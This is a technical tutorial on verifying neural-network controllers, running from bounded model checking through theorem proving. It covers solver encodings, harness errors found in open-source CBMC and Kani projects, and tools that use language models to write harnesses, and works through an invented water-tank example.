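# Bounded Model Checking Followed by Theorem Proving for Verifying Learned Components

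## Bounded checks, proofs and the systems they are applied to

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish whether a system meets a written specification of its behaviour. Engineers developed it for circuits, protocols and programs, whose logic people write by hand. Many controllers now contain a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training, and nobody can work out a network's rule by reading its weights. The examples in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) include cooling towers at CERN and advisory systems for pilots. Even after testing such a controller in a million situations, engineers may not know what it will do in a new one.

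One way to go further is to verify in two stages. In the first stage, bounded model checking (BMC), a solver searches every behaviour within a stated bound, such as a number of steps or a range of inputs, for a violation of the specification. The specification formally states what the system must do and under which assumptions. In the second stage, theorem proving, a person or a program proves the fragments on which safety depends, without the bound. If the solver finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, which is a concrete input or run that satisfies the assumptions and breaks the specification. If the search finishes without finding one, the engineer has a clean result, but it is less obvious what, if anything, that result certifies.

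### Why the search comes before the proof

Bounded checking comes before proof because it can save time. When people fail to prove a statement, they often cannot tell from the failure alone whether the statement is false. *Automatic Proof and Disproof in Isabelle/HOL* (Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow, 2011) reports that novices and experts alike lose hours or days on impossible proofs. The error is often small, and the proof tends to be easy once it is corrected. A counterexample reduces the lost time to seconds by showing a case in which the statement fails.

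Isabelle, a proof assistant in which people write proofs that the computer checks, comes with two counterexample finders. One of them, Quickcheck, evaluates a conjecture on concrete values, which it either picks at random or enumerates up to a size limit. Blanchette and his co-authors give the example of a conjecture about looking up an element in two joined lists, in which the user has typed the name of the first list where the second belongs. Enumeration immediately finds a counterexample with one element in each list. Random testing typically misses it even after hundreds of attempts, because a random position almost always lies beyond the end of both lists. The developers therefore made enumeration the default.

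Nitpick, the other finder, translates the conjecture into a problem for a solver and looks for a finite counterexample. If the conjecture covers all natural numbers, Nitpick works with only 0 to K − 1 for some K. It also unrolls some recursive definitions a fixed number of times, which Blanchette and colleagues compare to bounded model checking. So people who tried to refute a conjecture before proving it were already, in part, running a bounded check first. Isabelle can start both tools automatically on each new conjecture, because people tend to trust what they have just written and forget to test it. Isabelle's manual for Nitpick also suggests using the tool to try to refute the statement "False" under a set of axioms. To do so, Nitpick must find a model of the axioms, and if it finds none, the axioms may contradict one another.

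When the statement is true, the solver may run for a long time and return nothing that helps with the proof, although one proof method, k-induction, does reuse the bounded check as one of its two parts. Still, the search takes mostly machine time, whereas a person can spend hours trying to prove a statement that is false.

### Networks, states and runs

A neural network of the simplest kind passes a list of numbers through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for rectified linear unit) that function is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually omits it, so that the output can be negative. Two units are enough for an example:

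f(z) = 2·max(0, z − 1) − max(0, z − 3)

This function is 0 up to z = 1, then rises with slope 2 until z = 3 and with slope 1 after that. Larger ReLU networks are also piecewise linear. Once we know which units output zero, the rest is linear arithmetic.

Even a network with a few dozen units can be hard to verify, because the units' outputs can be zero or non-zero in so many combinations. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, trained a network to dock one spacecraft with another. They cut each of its two hidden layers from 256 units to 20 to keep verification time reasonable. The remaining 40 units still allow up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. Deciding whether such a network has a given property is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

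A network by itself maps inputs to outputs, whereas a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which it acts next. The standard description of such a process is a transition system, which consists of a set of states S, a set of initial states I, and a relation T that holds between two states when the second can follow the first. A run is a sequence of states that begins in I and in which T holds between each state and the next. A state is reachable if some run contains it.

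*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003), a survey of the field, uses the example of two processes that compete for a shared resource. Each process is either outside the part of its program that uses the resource (0) or inside it (1), which gives a set S of four states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Runs start in 00. From there the system can move to 01 or 10, and from every other state it returns to 00. No run reaches 11, the state in which both processes are inside.

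Specifications of such systems fall into two broad classes. A safety property requires that no run reaches a bad state, which here is 11. A liveness property requires that every run eventually reaches a good state, such as one in which the first process gets its turn. Mandal and colleagues specify one of each for their spacecraft. Its speed must never exceed a limit that depends on its distance from the other craft (safety), and it must eventually enter a square 0.7 metres wide around that craft (liveness).

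The difference between safety and liveness properties matters for a bounded search because they have different kinds of counterexample. A finite run that ends in a bad state refutes a safety property, whatever happens afterwards. Refuting a liveness property takes an infinite run that never reaches the good state, and a finite search can find such a run only as a loop. For example, the two-process system may alternate between 00 and 10 forever, so the first process never gets its turn. A run of k steps that has neither reached the good state nor closed into a loop might still reach that state on step k + 1.

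### Solvers and the bounded formula

A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether some assignment makes the formula true. If so, it returns SAT, for satisfiable, along with the assignment. If no assignment works, it returns UNSAT. The formula (a or b) and (not a) is satisfiable, with a false and b true. Adding "and (not b)" makes it unsatisfiable. An SMT solver (satisfiability modulo theories) decides the same question for formulas that may also contain statements about other objects, such as numbers. For example, it can determine that x > 3, y > 0 and x + y < 2 cannot all be true.

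Bounded model checking turns the search for a bad run into a question of this kind. Write B(s) for "s is a bad state". For a safety property and a bound of k steps, the formula is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ B(s₁) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ))

The formula is true when s₀ is an initial state, each state can follow the one before it, and at least one of the k + 1 states is bad. Any assignment that satisfies it gives a run that breaks the specification.

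Biere and colleagues work this through for the two processes after planting a fault, an extra transition from 10 to 11. For k = 2 the formula is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ B(s₁) ∨ B(s₂))

and the assignment 00, 10, 11 satisfies it. With k = 1 the solver would have answered UNSAT, because one step from 00 leads only to 01 or 10. The faulty system therefore passes the check at one bound and fails at the next. In practice users start with a small k and raise it until the solver finds a counterexample, the problem becomes too hard, or k reaches a completeness threshold, a run length at which a clean result counts as a proof for runs of every length.

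Biere, Cimatti and colleagues proposed the method in 1999 in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, using a SAT solver to do the search. Model checkers of the time stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a compact graph form of Boolean functions, and for larger designs these graphs outgrew the available memory. One test case was a circuit that gives its users exclusive access to a shared resource in turn. They checked the liveness property that every request is eventually acknowledged. In a faulty version with 15 cells, the better of two BDD-based model checkers took 1,429 seconds to find a counterexample, while the two SAT procedures took about a second or less.

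For the correct version of the same circuit, nobody knew how long a counterexample might have to be, so the 1999 paper could report only that there was none of length 5 and none of length 10. The 2003 survey states that BMC cannot prove the absence of errors in most realistic cases, and it describes model checking in general as a technique that people often use to find errors rather than to show that there are none. Chip makers still adopted BMC within three years. The Computer-Aided Verification conference gave its 2018 award jointly to this work and to Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda's extension of it to software, according to the *Bounded Model Checking* page of Johannes Kepler University in Linz.

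### The query to a neural-network verifier

A neural-network verifier is a solver that specialises in one kind of question. The user supplies a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output, and wants to know whether Q holds for the output whenever P holds for the input. The verifier looks for an exception. It asks whether some input x satisfies

P(x) ∧ ¬Q(N(x))

SAT means that such an input exists and the property fails. UNSAT, the result the engineer hopes for, means that every input in the region P gives an acceptable output.

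Daggitt and colleagues give the example of a car that must stay on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step the network receives the current and previous readings of the car's position, x₀ and x₁, and returns a change of velocity. P is the condition that both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. Q is the condition that |N(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25, which keeps the network's output close to a simple linear rule. The solver therefore searches for a pair of readings in that range at which the network strays from the rule by 1.25 or more. An UNSAT result rules this out for all of the infinitely many pairs, which sampling cannot do.

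A SAT answer is easier to check than an UNSAT one, because anyone can confirm it by running the network on the input that the verifier returned. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains how the rules of the annual verifier competition account for this difference. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample, which the organisers test by running the network. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores zero. Outside competitions too, a verifier that stops early without finding a counterexample has not shown that the property holds.

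A query of this kind concerns one use of the network, whereas a controller uses its network at every step. To search runs of k steps, the solver has to reason about k copies of the same network joined by the rest of the system. Until recently, the common query format did not allow for this. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), version 1.0 of the format assumed a single network with one input and one output, so users merged several copies into one file before verification, and the file they verified was no longer the one they deployed. Version 2.0 lets a query declare that two networks are the same, and a solver can then reuse what it has worked out about one for the other. It also formally defines the answers, which version 1.0 did not. A query is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all its assertions true together, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

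### What a theorem prover adds

In a theorem prover, a person or a program builds a proof step by step, and a small kernel checks each step. In Isabelle, only the kernel can create theorems. Other parts of the software can search for a proof by any method, including calling external solvers, but the kernel normally checks the result before Isabelle accepts it. A user can choose to trust an outside tool without that check, and Isabelle then records that the check was skipped.

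For learned components the main gain is freedom from the bound on run length. Daggitt and colleagues note that automatic tools which analyse a network together with its surroundings usually give guarantees for a limited time only, and that these tools slow down quickly as the system or the time span grows. They divide the work instead. Let N be the network, ψ a condition on the network alone, and Φ the safety property of the whole system. They then need two facts:

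ψ(N), and for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ holds of the system with f as its controller

A neural-network verifier establishes the first fact, and a theorem prover establishes the second. For the car, ψ is the condition on pairs of readings given above, and Φ is the property that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives, provided the wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. Daggitt and his co-authors carried out the proof in four provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

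The second fact doesn't depend on a particular network, so if the engineers retrain the controller, they have to run the verifier again but can keep the proof. The range of ±3.25 in ψ is still a bound, but on inputs instead of steps, and the proof has to show that the readings stay inside it. The same tools can also justify a control envelope, a rule that gives each state a set of actions proved safe, any of which the controller may choose.

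### A water tank as a worked example

The car already has a proof, so a smaller example makes it easier to follow both stages from the beginning. This example is an invented controller for a water tank, with numbers chosen only to keep the arithmetic short.

The state is a single real number x, the water level. It starts somewhere between 0 and 1. On each step one unit of water flows in, and a small ReLU network N reads the level and sets the outflow N(x). The next level is

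x′ = x + 1 − N(x)

The definition allows the outflow to be negative. If N(x) is negative, the controller pumps water in. The specification is that x must never exceed 10.

As a transition system, the tank has the real numbers as its states and the interval [0, 1] as its initial states, and T(x, x′) holds exactly when x′ = x + 1 − N(x). The bad states are those with x > 10, so this is a safety property, and any counterexample is a finite run that ends with the level above 10. Since the level is a real number, the check calls for an SMT solver or a neural-network verifier, and the formula for k steps becomes

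0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1 ∧ x₁ = x₀ + 1 − N(x₀) ∧ … ∧ xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + 1 − N(xₖ₋₁) ∧ (x₀ > 10 ∨ … ∨ xₖ > 10)

The unrolled formula contains k copies of the network N. With k and the weights of N fixed, the only unknown is the starting level x₀, because each level determines the next.

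## Choosing the fragment and writing its specification

The tank's state is a single number, and its specification fits in one line. In a larger system, engineers first have to decide which part to verify, because solvers can rarely handle the whole system at once and some parts have no useful property that anyone can write as a formula. A system with a learned component usually has four candidates: the network alone, the network together with the process it controls, a filter that checks the network's proposed actions, and the code that computes the reward during training.

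### Four candidate fragments

A specification of the network alone can only relate its inputs to its outputs. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe two common examples. A network f that sorts images into classes is robust around a particular image x* if, for every image x,

d(x*, x) ≤ ε implies f(x*) = f(x)

Here d measures the distance between two images and ε is a small number, so the condition means no small change to x* alters its class. A network that assesses people is fair with respect to a feature such as sex if f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of inputs that differ only in that feature. Both conditions are precise enough for a neural-network verifier to check. But they concern single uses of the network, so a network that meets them may still steer a car off the road.

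To rule that out, the specification must cover both the network and the process it controls. The tank's limit of 10 requires this, since the level depends on the inflow as well as on N. The engineer must therefore write down how the process responds to each action, and the result holds only if the process responds that way.

The filter and the reward code are ordinary programs. The filter's specification can require that it never lets an inadmissible action through, whatever the network proposes. For the reward code, the specification can require, for example, that no run that breaks a safety rule scores higher than one that follows it. Neither specification refers to the network's weights, so both results still hold after retraining.

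The choice of fragment depends on what keeps the system safe. If a filter can replace any action, engineers can verify the filter and leave the network out. If the network acts directly, they have to verify the loop or find a condition on the network that guarantees the loop is safe, as Daggitt and colleagues did for their car.

### Conditions that have no formula

Suppose a car must brake whenever its camera image shows a pedestrian. Braking is easy to specify because it is one of the network's outputs. The condition is hard to specify because it would have to be a formula over pixel values that is true of every image with a pedestrian in it and false of all others. Xie and colleagues discuss the same problem with stop signs, where the formula would have to cover every position, shape, angle and colour in which a sign can appear. They point out that if someone could write this formula, it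 could serve as the detector and nobody would need machine learning. Pedestrians are even harder to specify because they have no standard shape.

Xie and colleagues propose to let a second network supply the missing term. They train a network g, which they call a specification network, for the single task of recognising stop signs. The property of the driving network f then becomes

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

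Both networks translate into the same kind of formula, with a variable and a constraint for each unit. An existing verifier can therefore search for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate". Xie and colleagues built such a tool by extending the input language of Marabou, a neural-network verifier, and left its core largely unchanged.

A specification network can also limit the search to realistic images. Without this limit, verifiers often return counterexamples that look nothing like the images the network will receive in use, and engineers learn little from them. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this badly for inputs unlike its training data. The specification can therefore require the property only for images that the autoencoder reproduces to within some error ε.

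A proof of such a property only relates f to g, so when g misses a real stop sign, the property places no constraint on f. If both networks were trained on the same images, they may miss the same signs, and the solver would not report these failures. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture. This makes shared mistakes less likely, but the proof does not rule them out.

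Their experiments used small ReLU networks for handwritten digits and German traffic signs, and they shrank the sign images to 16 × 16 pixels. One property required f to output a given class whenever g recognised that class. The tool proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. For the digit networks, it found counterexamples in every case except one, which timed out. Two other properties, one of which used an autoencoder, failed on both datasets. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy any of these properties, and they believe the low resolution explains the successful proofs. A property of this form also holds trivially if g never recognises the class. Engineers can rule this out by using the solver to find an image on which g does recognise it.

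### A harness line by line

Programs such as a filter or a reward function rarely raise the pedestrian problem, because their inputs are already numbers and flags with a defined meaning. Bounded model checkers exist that work directly on source code, among them CBMC for C and Kani for Rust. To use one, an engineer writes a harness, which is a short piece of code that supplies the inputs, the assumptions, the surroundings and the property. A harness for the invented water tank could look like this in C:

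```c
1  void tank_harness(void) {
2    double x = nondet_double();
3    __CPROVER_assume(0 <= x && x <= 1);
4    for (int i = 0; i < K; i++) {
5      double outflow = N(x);
6      x = x + 1 - outflow;
7      __CPROVER_assert(x <= 10, "level");
8    }
9  }
```

Line 2 creates a symbolic input, a value that the solver can set freely. Line 3 is an assumption that restricts this value to the permitted starting levels, from 0 to 1. Line 4 sets the bound K, a fixed number. CBMC writes out the loop body K times before it calls the solver.

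Line 5 runs the code under test, here the network written as a C function. Line 6 models the environment by fixing the inflow at exactly one unit per step. The harness also assumes a perfect sensor, because line 5 passes the true level to the network. The solver cannot check whether a real tank behaves this way. Line 7 asserts the property that must hold after each step. Together, the lines encode essentially the same check as the formula for k steps.

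Only line 5 contains the controller. The engineer wrote the other lines for the check, and a mistake in them makes the solver solve a different problem without warning.

### Harnesses in open-source projects

In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026) examined how often people make such mistakes in existing uses of CBMC and Kani. They searched public code for annotations and build files specific to the two tools and found 1,602 candidate repositories. Removing copies, tutorials and benchmarks left 457. From these they chose 12 projects per tool, preferring popular and mature ones from different fields. The projects are all conventional software, including an operating-system kernel for embedded devices, several cryptographic libraries and a Bitcoin library. They contain 2,005 verification artifacts, each of which is a harness with its settings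 and related files.

Scripts measured the size of each harness and counted its assumptions, stand-in functions and loop bounds. One author classified the properties in three projects by hand, then a language model classified the rest and returned unclear cases to the author. The model also flagged assertions that seemed to express something other than their writers intended, and the author reviewed these reports. Finally, the researchers reran every artifact with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory.

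The median harness is seven lines long, and three-quarters have fewer than 15 lines. Sixty-three per cent state at least one assumption about the inputs, and 31.2% replace some function with a simpler model of it. Fifty-four per cent set explicit loop bounds. The median of their largest bounds is two, although one artifact goes up to 1,515. A bound of two can be enough if the loop never runs longer, and all 24 projects use unwinding assertions, which fail if a loop could exceed its bound. But only three projects contain loop invariants, which are conditions that hold on every pass through a loop and make it possible to reason about any number of passes.

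Kolyakov and colleagues also found that developers mostly rely on the tool's default checks. They kept nearly all of these on, but enabled only about half of CBMC's optional checks and none of Kani's. They also chose a narrow set of fragments to verify. A typical harness covers 98% of the lines it can reach, but a project's harnesses together cover between 1 and 264 functions, in projects that have between 35 and 12,570. The share of functions covered falls as projects get larger.

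Specification errors turned up in 35 harnesses across ten projects, and 34 of those harnesses still passed verification. The errors affected under 2% of the artifacts but more than a third of the projects, and the count includes only errors that the model detected and the author confirmed. The assertion was wrong in 24 cases, and in the other 11 the harness checked the assertion under the wrong conditions.

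Five of the faulty assertions contain the same slip. One of them comes from s2n-tls, a library for encrypted connections, and compares two bytes, `hi` and `lo`, with a stored number:

```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

The expression `hi << 8` shifts the upper byte into place, and the `|` is meant to combine it with the lower byte. But C evaluates `==` before `|`, so the program first compares `lo` alone with the stored number and then combines the result with the shifted upper byte. If `hi` is not zero, the combined value is also non-zero, which C treats as true, so the assertion passes whatever the stored number is. The comparison only matters when `hi` is zero, so even a function that discarded the upper byte would pass.

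The other example comes from x86_64, a Rust library for working with processor hardware. Its harness tries to separate the addresses for which a function should panic, which means stop with an error, from those for which it should work normally:

```rust
let p = addr != A || addr != B;
kani::assume(p == panic_mode);
```

A and B are different, so no address can equal both. At least one of the two inequalities therefore always holds, which makes p always true. When the harness checks normal operation, `panic_mode` is false, so the assumption becomes true = false and rules out every input. The solver then correctly reports that no permitted input violates the assertion, a result called vacuous because there are no permitted inputs.

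### Checks before trusting a harness

A vacuous harness is easy to detect. The engineer replaces the assertion with one that is always false and runs the check again. If the solver still reports no violation, the harness has excluded every run that would reach the assertion. Isabelle users test a set of axioms in the same way, by asking Nitpick to refute "False".

Some bad assumptions pass this test. Suppose the tank's engineer has seen in simulations that the level stays low, and adds a line at the start of the loop to make the solver's work easier:

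```c
__CPROVER_assume(x <= 7);
```

If the controller does keep the level low, this assumption is satisfiable at every step, so a false assertion fails as it should. But the harness then checks almost nothing about the controller, because the assumption already limits the level. If the level is at most 7 before a step, it is at most 8 − N(x) afterwards, so it can exceed 10 only if the controller pumps in more than two units in one step.

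The engineer can expose the problem by replacing the network with a planted fault, N = 0, which never lets any water out. The level then rises by one on each step, so a run that starts at 1 reaches 11 after ten steps. The original harness reports this run when K is at least 10. With K = 9 the level reaches at most 10, which the specification permits, so the planted fault also shows whether the bound is large enough to expose this failure. The harness with the extra assumption passes N = 0 for every K, because it discards each run before the level gets near the limit.

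One planted fault tests a harness against only one kind of failure. Kolyakov and colleagues suggest mutation testing, in which a tool makes many small changes to the code and the engineer checks which ones the harness misses. They also recommend using defects from the project's own history. For a learned component, an earlier version of the network that is known to fail would serve the same purpose.

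It also helps to state the property a second way and ask the solver for a case in which the two versions disagree. For the two bytes, the second version could require that dividing the stored number by 256 gives `hi` with remainder `lo`. With `hi` = 1, `lo` = 0 and a stored number of 0, the original assertion passes and the new one fails. For the tank, the second version could require that the starting level plus the number of steps minus the total outflow never exceeds 10. This would catch a mistake in line 7 but not the assumption x ≤ 7, which removes the dangerous runs before either version applies.

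The second version should come from the requirement, not the code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how easily code can shape the specifications that language models write. They gave three models the written requirements and the code of 903 faulty C programs from programming contests, without mentioning that the code was faulty. A faithful specification should fail on such a program, but 185 of the 1,730 specifications with valid syntax passed. The researchers classified 74 of these as too weak to expose the fault and 111 as descriptions of what the faulty code did. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that counted as faithful. The exact shares are uncertain because the classification relied on test runs and agreed only moderately with human judgement, and because the models ran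 with reasoning mode off.

Copying the code into the specification can also look like success when the code is correct. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a program computes the number of cells in a figure as 2n(n − 1) + 1. A model given only the code wrote a specification with the same formula, and the verifier proved it immediately because it was comparing the formula with itself. The requirement defines the figure step by step, and the verifier could not prove a specification that followed this definition.

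### Harnesses written by language models

Several systems from 2026 use language models to write harnesses or specifications, and they differ mainly in how they check the model's output. *HarnessLLM* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) starts from a Rust project's existing tests, which already show sensible ways to call each function. A model turns the fixed values in a test into symbolic inputs. The tool then runs the rewritten test with the original values and compares its execution with that of the original test. It also flags types and functions the model invented to satisfy the compiler. The tool produced harnesses that compile for all 294 calling scenarios it extracted from nine projects, and these exposed six real bugs. However, it removes the tests' own assertions, so the harnesses check only for memory errors and crashes. *KaPilot* (2026) describes a system that writes specifications for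 Kani starting from documented safety concerns, which gives it a source besides the code.

*AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the choices: which functions to include, how far to unroll each loop and what to assume about the surroundings. It checks that C code for embedded devices is memory-safe, meaning that the code reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use.

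One of their examples shows how a slightly too strict environment model can hide a bug. A function writes records into a ten-place array, and its loop runs one step too far. The number of records comes from another function, which the harness replaces with a stand-in. If the stand-in returns at most 9, even the extra write fits in the array and the check passes. If it can return 10, the solver finds a write past the end.

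AutoSOUP therefore begins with stand-ins that can return almost anything. It starts from the file that contains the target function, sets all loop bounds to 1, and adds files while the solver stays within its time and memory limits. It then raises the bounds of loops that keep the solver from reaching a memory access or exposing a violation there. At this point, the loose stand-ins cause many false alarms, and on average about 71% of the reachable memory conditions fail. For each alarm, a language model proposes an assumption that would remove the alarm.

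Conventional program analysis then tests the proposal. The harness must still compile and call the intended function, the alarm must disappear, and neither the amount of covered code nor the number of checked conditions may fall. An assumption like the one in x86_64 would fail these tests because it leaves no code to cover, but x ≤ 7 in the tank example would pass because every line still runs with a working controller.

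To catch such assumptions, AutoSOUP checks the places where the real program calls the function. If the callers guarantee the assumption, AutoSOUP keeps it in the harness, where engineers can read it. If a caller can break it and cause the memory error, the system reports a bug. If a caller can break it without causing an error, the assumption was too strict, and the system weakens it.

In a larger test with known faults, Amusuo and colleagues reintroduced 60 published vulnerabilities into three embedded operating systems by undoing the fixes. With its smaller search scope, AutoSOUP exposed 40 of them. Codex, a general coding agent that received the goal and the success criteria but no method, exposed 17, and Seeker, an earlier verification tool, exposed 25. Inaccurate environment models explain 14 of the faults that Codex missed but only two of those that AutoSOUP missed. AutoSOUP also led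 the researchers to 20 new vulnerabilities. On average, a harness took a little over two hours to generate and cost about three dollars.

For one function that reads the options in network packets, AutoSOUP produced the same assumption about packet length as the experts who maintain the code. It set the loop bound to 2 instead of the experts' 41 because no memory access in the included code depended on further passes.

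Checking the callers is the weakest part of the method, because a language model also infers what the callers guarantee. The system may miss callers that reach the function indirectly. Amusuo and colleagues consider it an open problem to judge automatically whether assumptions are correct, so an engineer still has to read the assumptions in the finished harness.

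## Running the bounded check

Once the harness has passed these tests, the engineer can start the solver. The engineer then has to decide how to encode the network in the formula, which engine to search it with, and what to do with a counterexample.

### One copy of the network per step

A neural-network verifier has no notion of time. To ask it about a run, the engineer places one copy of the network per step side by side and ties the copies together with the transition relation. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, automated this encoding in a tool called whiRL, which checks learned controllers for computer networks with Marabou. It merges k copies of the controller into one larger network with k times as many inputs. The input condition P requires the first group of inputs to be an initial state, and each later group to follow from the group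 before it and the output the network gave there. The output condition requires at least one of the k states to be bad. (whiRL's k counts states, so k = 1 is a single use of the network.)

The transition relation is usually the hardest part to write. It is one equation for the tank, but for Aurora, a network that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet, it has to describe how the rest of the internet reacts. Aurora's input is 30 numbers, three measurements for each of its last ten decisions. This window shifts by one place after every step, so nine of the ten entries must reappear in the next state. The new entry depends on unpredictable traffic, and whiRL leaves most of it unconstrained.

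When Eliyahu and his co-authors cannot describe a reaction exactly, they make T too permissive, so that it allows every step that can really happen and may also allow some that cannot. If the check finds no counterexample in this larger set of runs, there is none in the real runs it includes. A counterexample that contains an impossible step is called spurious.

### How case splits multiply

A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ patterns of zero and non-zero outputs, and k copies of it have up to 2ᵏⁿ. Aurora's network has 48 units, so a five-step check, which uses five copies, involves 240 units and up to 2²⁴⁰ patterns, or about 1.8 × 10⁷². In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) settled a query with five copies of this network in about 4.5 hours, as part of a proof for runs of any length, so their solver cannot have gone through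 the patterns one at a time.

Solvers avoid most of the patterns by computing bounds first. If the network's inputs lie in known ranges, simple arithmetic, called bound propagation, gives a range for the input z of each unit. When that range lies entirely on one side of zero, only one case is possible and the solver does not need to split on that unit. For the undecided units, the solver uses branch-and-bound. It picks one unit, considers z ≤ 0 and z > 0 separately, and recomputes the bounds in each branch, where they are tighter. If the bounds show that a branch contains no violation, the solver drops it along with every pattern inside it.

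### The tank with network A

Suppose training has produced this network for the invented tank:

N(x) = 0.25·max(0, x − 7)

This network, called A, keeps the valve shut at levels up to 7 and releases a quarter of any excess above 7. A run of eleven steps uses the network eleven times, and its one unit can be in either of two cases each time, which allows 2¹¹ = 2,048 patterns. Bound propagation leaves only one. The level starts between 0 and 1 and rises by one per step while the valve is shut, so after six steps it lies between 6 and 7, and the unit has output zero every time so far. After seven steps the level lies between 7 and 8, and it keeps rising, so the unit is in its other case from then on.

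The next level is x + 1 when x is below 7 and 0.75x + 2.75 when x is above 7. Both expressions grow with x, so a run that starts higher stays higher, and the run from x = 1 gives the highest level at every step. The right-hand column of the table gives an upper bound from a cruder calculation.

| Step | Level, starting from 1 | Upper bound from plain intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
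| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 8.75 | 9 |
| 9 | 9.31 | 9.81 |
| 10 | 9.73 | 10.5 |
| 11 | 10.05 | 11.11 |

At K = 10 the solver returns UNSAT, so no run of ten steps breaks the limit of 10. At K = 11 it returns a run that does, such as the one from x = 1. Every starting level above about 0.84 fails at step 11, and all the others fail at step 12. A bound of 10 was just large enough to catch the planted fault N = 0, but it misses this failure because network A releases some water, which delays the overflow.

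The right-hand column shows how an analysis can raise a false alarm. After seven steps, the level is between 7 and 8 and the outflow is between 0 and 0.25. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two as independent. It combines the highest level, 8, with the lowest outflow, 0, and gets 9 for the next step, although a tank at level 8 releases 0.25. The error grows with each step. At step 10 the bound reaches 10.5, which is above the limit, but the true maximum is 9.73.

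There are two ways to remove this alarm. One is to split the starting range into smaller pieces. With 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1, the same arithmetic gives at most 9.93 at step 10, which proves that ten steps are safe. The other, called linear bound propagation, is to store each bound as a linear expression in the starting level instead of a number. The analysis then accounts for level and outflow depending on the same x, and here it finds the exact maximum.

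### What each engine's answer means

A complete solver eventually gives a definite answer to every query in its input language, if it has enough time and memory. Marabou, an SMT solver, is one example. Another option is to translate the query into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. If bound propagation has shown that a unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, four inequalities and a variable d that is 0 or 1 describe its output y exactly:

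y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

Setting d = 0 forces y = 0, and d = 1 forces y = z. The price of a definite answer is time.

Bound propagation alone is fast but can only return "holds", when the bound stays below the limit, or "unknown", when the bound exceeds it. An "unknown" may mean that the property is violated or that the bound is loose, as in the table. Modern verifiers therefore combine the methods. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that first place went to α,β-CROWN, which runs linear bound propagation on a graphics processor inside a branch-and-bound search. For smaller networks it also uses a mixed-integer program, with the propagated bounds as l and u.

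Reachability tools take the whole set of initial states, compute a set that contains every state the system can be in one step later, and repeat. This suits physical systems that move continuously between the controller's decisions. The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, because exact sets soon become too complicated to store. If no computed set includes a bad state, the system is safe for the length of time checked. If one does, the tool may not produce a run that reaches a bad state, and the engineer still has to find out whether such a run exists.

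Some solvers can return an answer between SAT and UNSAT. One is iSAT3, an SMT solver for formulas with exponentials and cosines, for which no general decision method exists. It narrows and splits ranges of values until they are very small. If it can't rule out what remains, it returns a "candidate solution", a small box of values in which each constraint can hold separately but perhaps not all together.

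For a ReLU controller with a linear environment, a sensible approach is to start with bound propagation and use a complete solver for whatever it cannot prove. If the environment follows differential equations, a reachability tool is often the only practical choice, and false alarms are likely.

### Early checks of learned controllers

In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues applied bounded model checking to a cart that balances a pole. A network with two hidden layers took the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed as inputs, and returned a force. Its units used an exponential function, and the physics involved sines and cosines, so the team chose iSAT3. They approximated the motion over each 20 milliseconds with ten smaller numerical steps, which they had to write out in full, producing more than 400 constraints.

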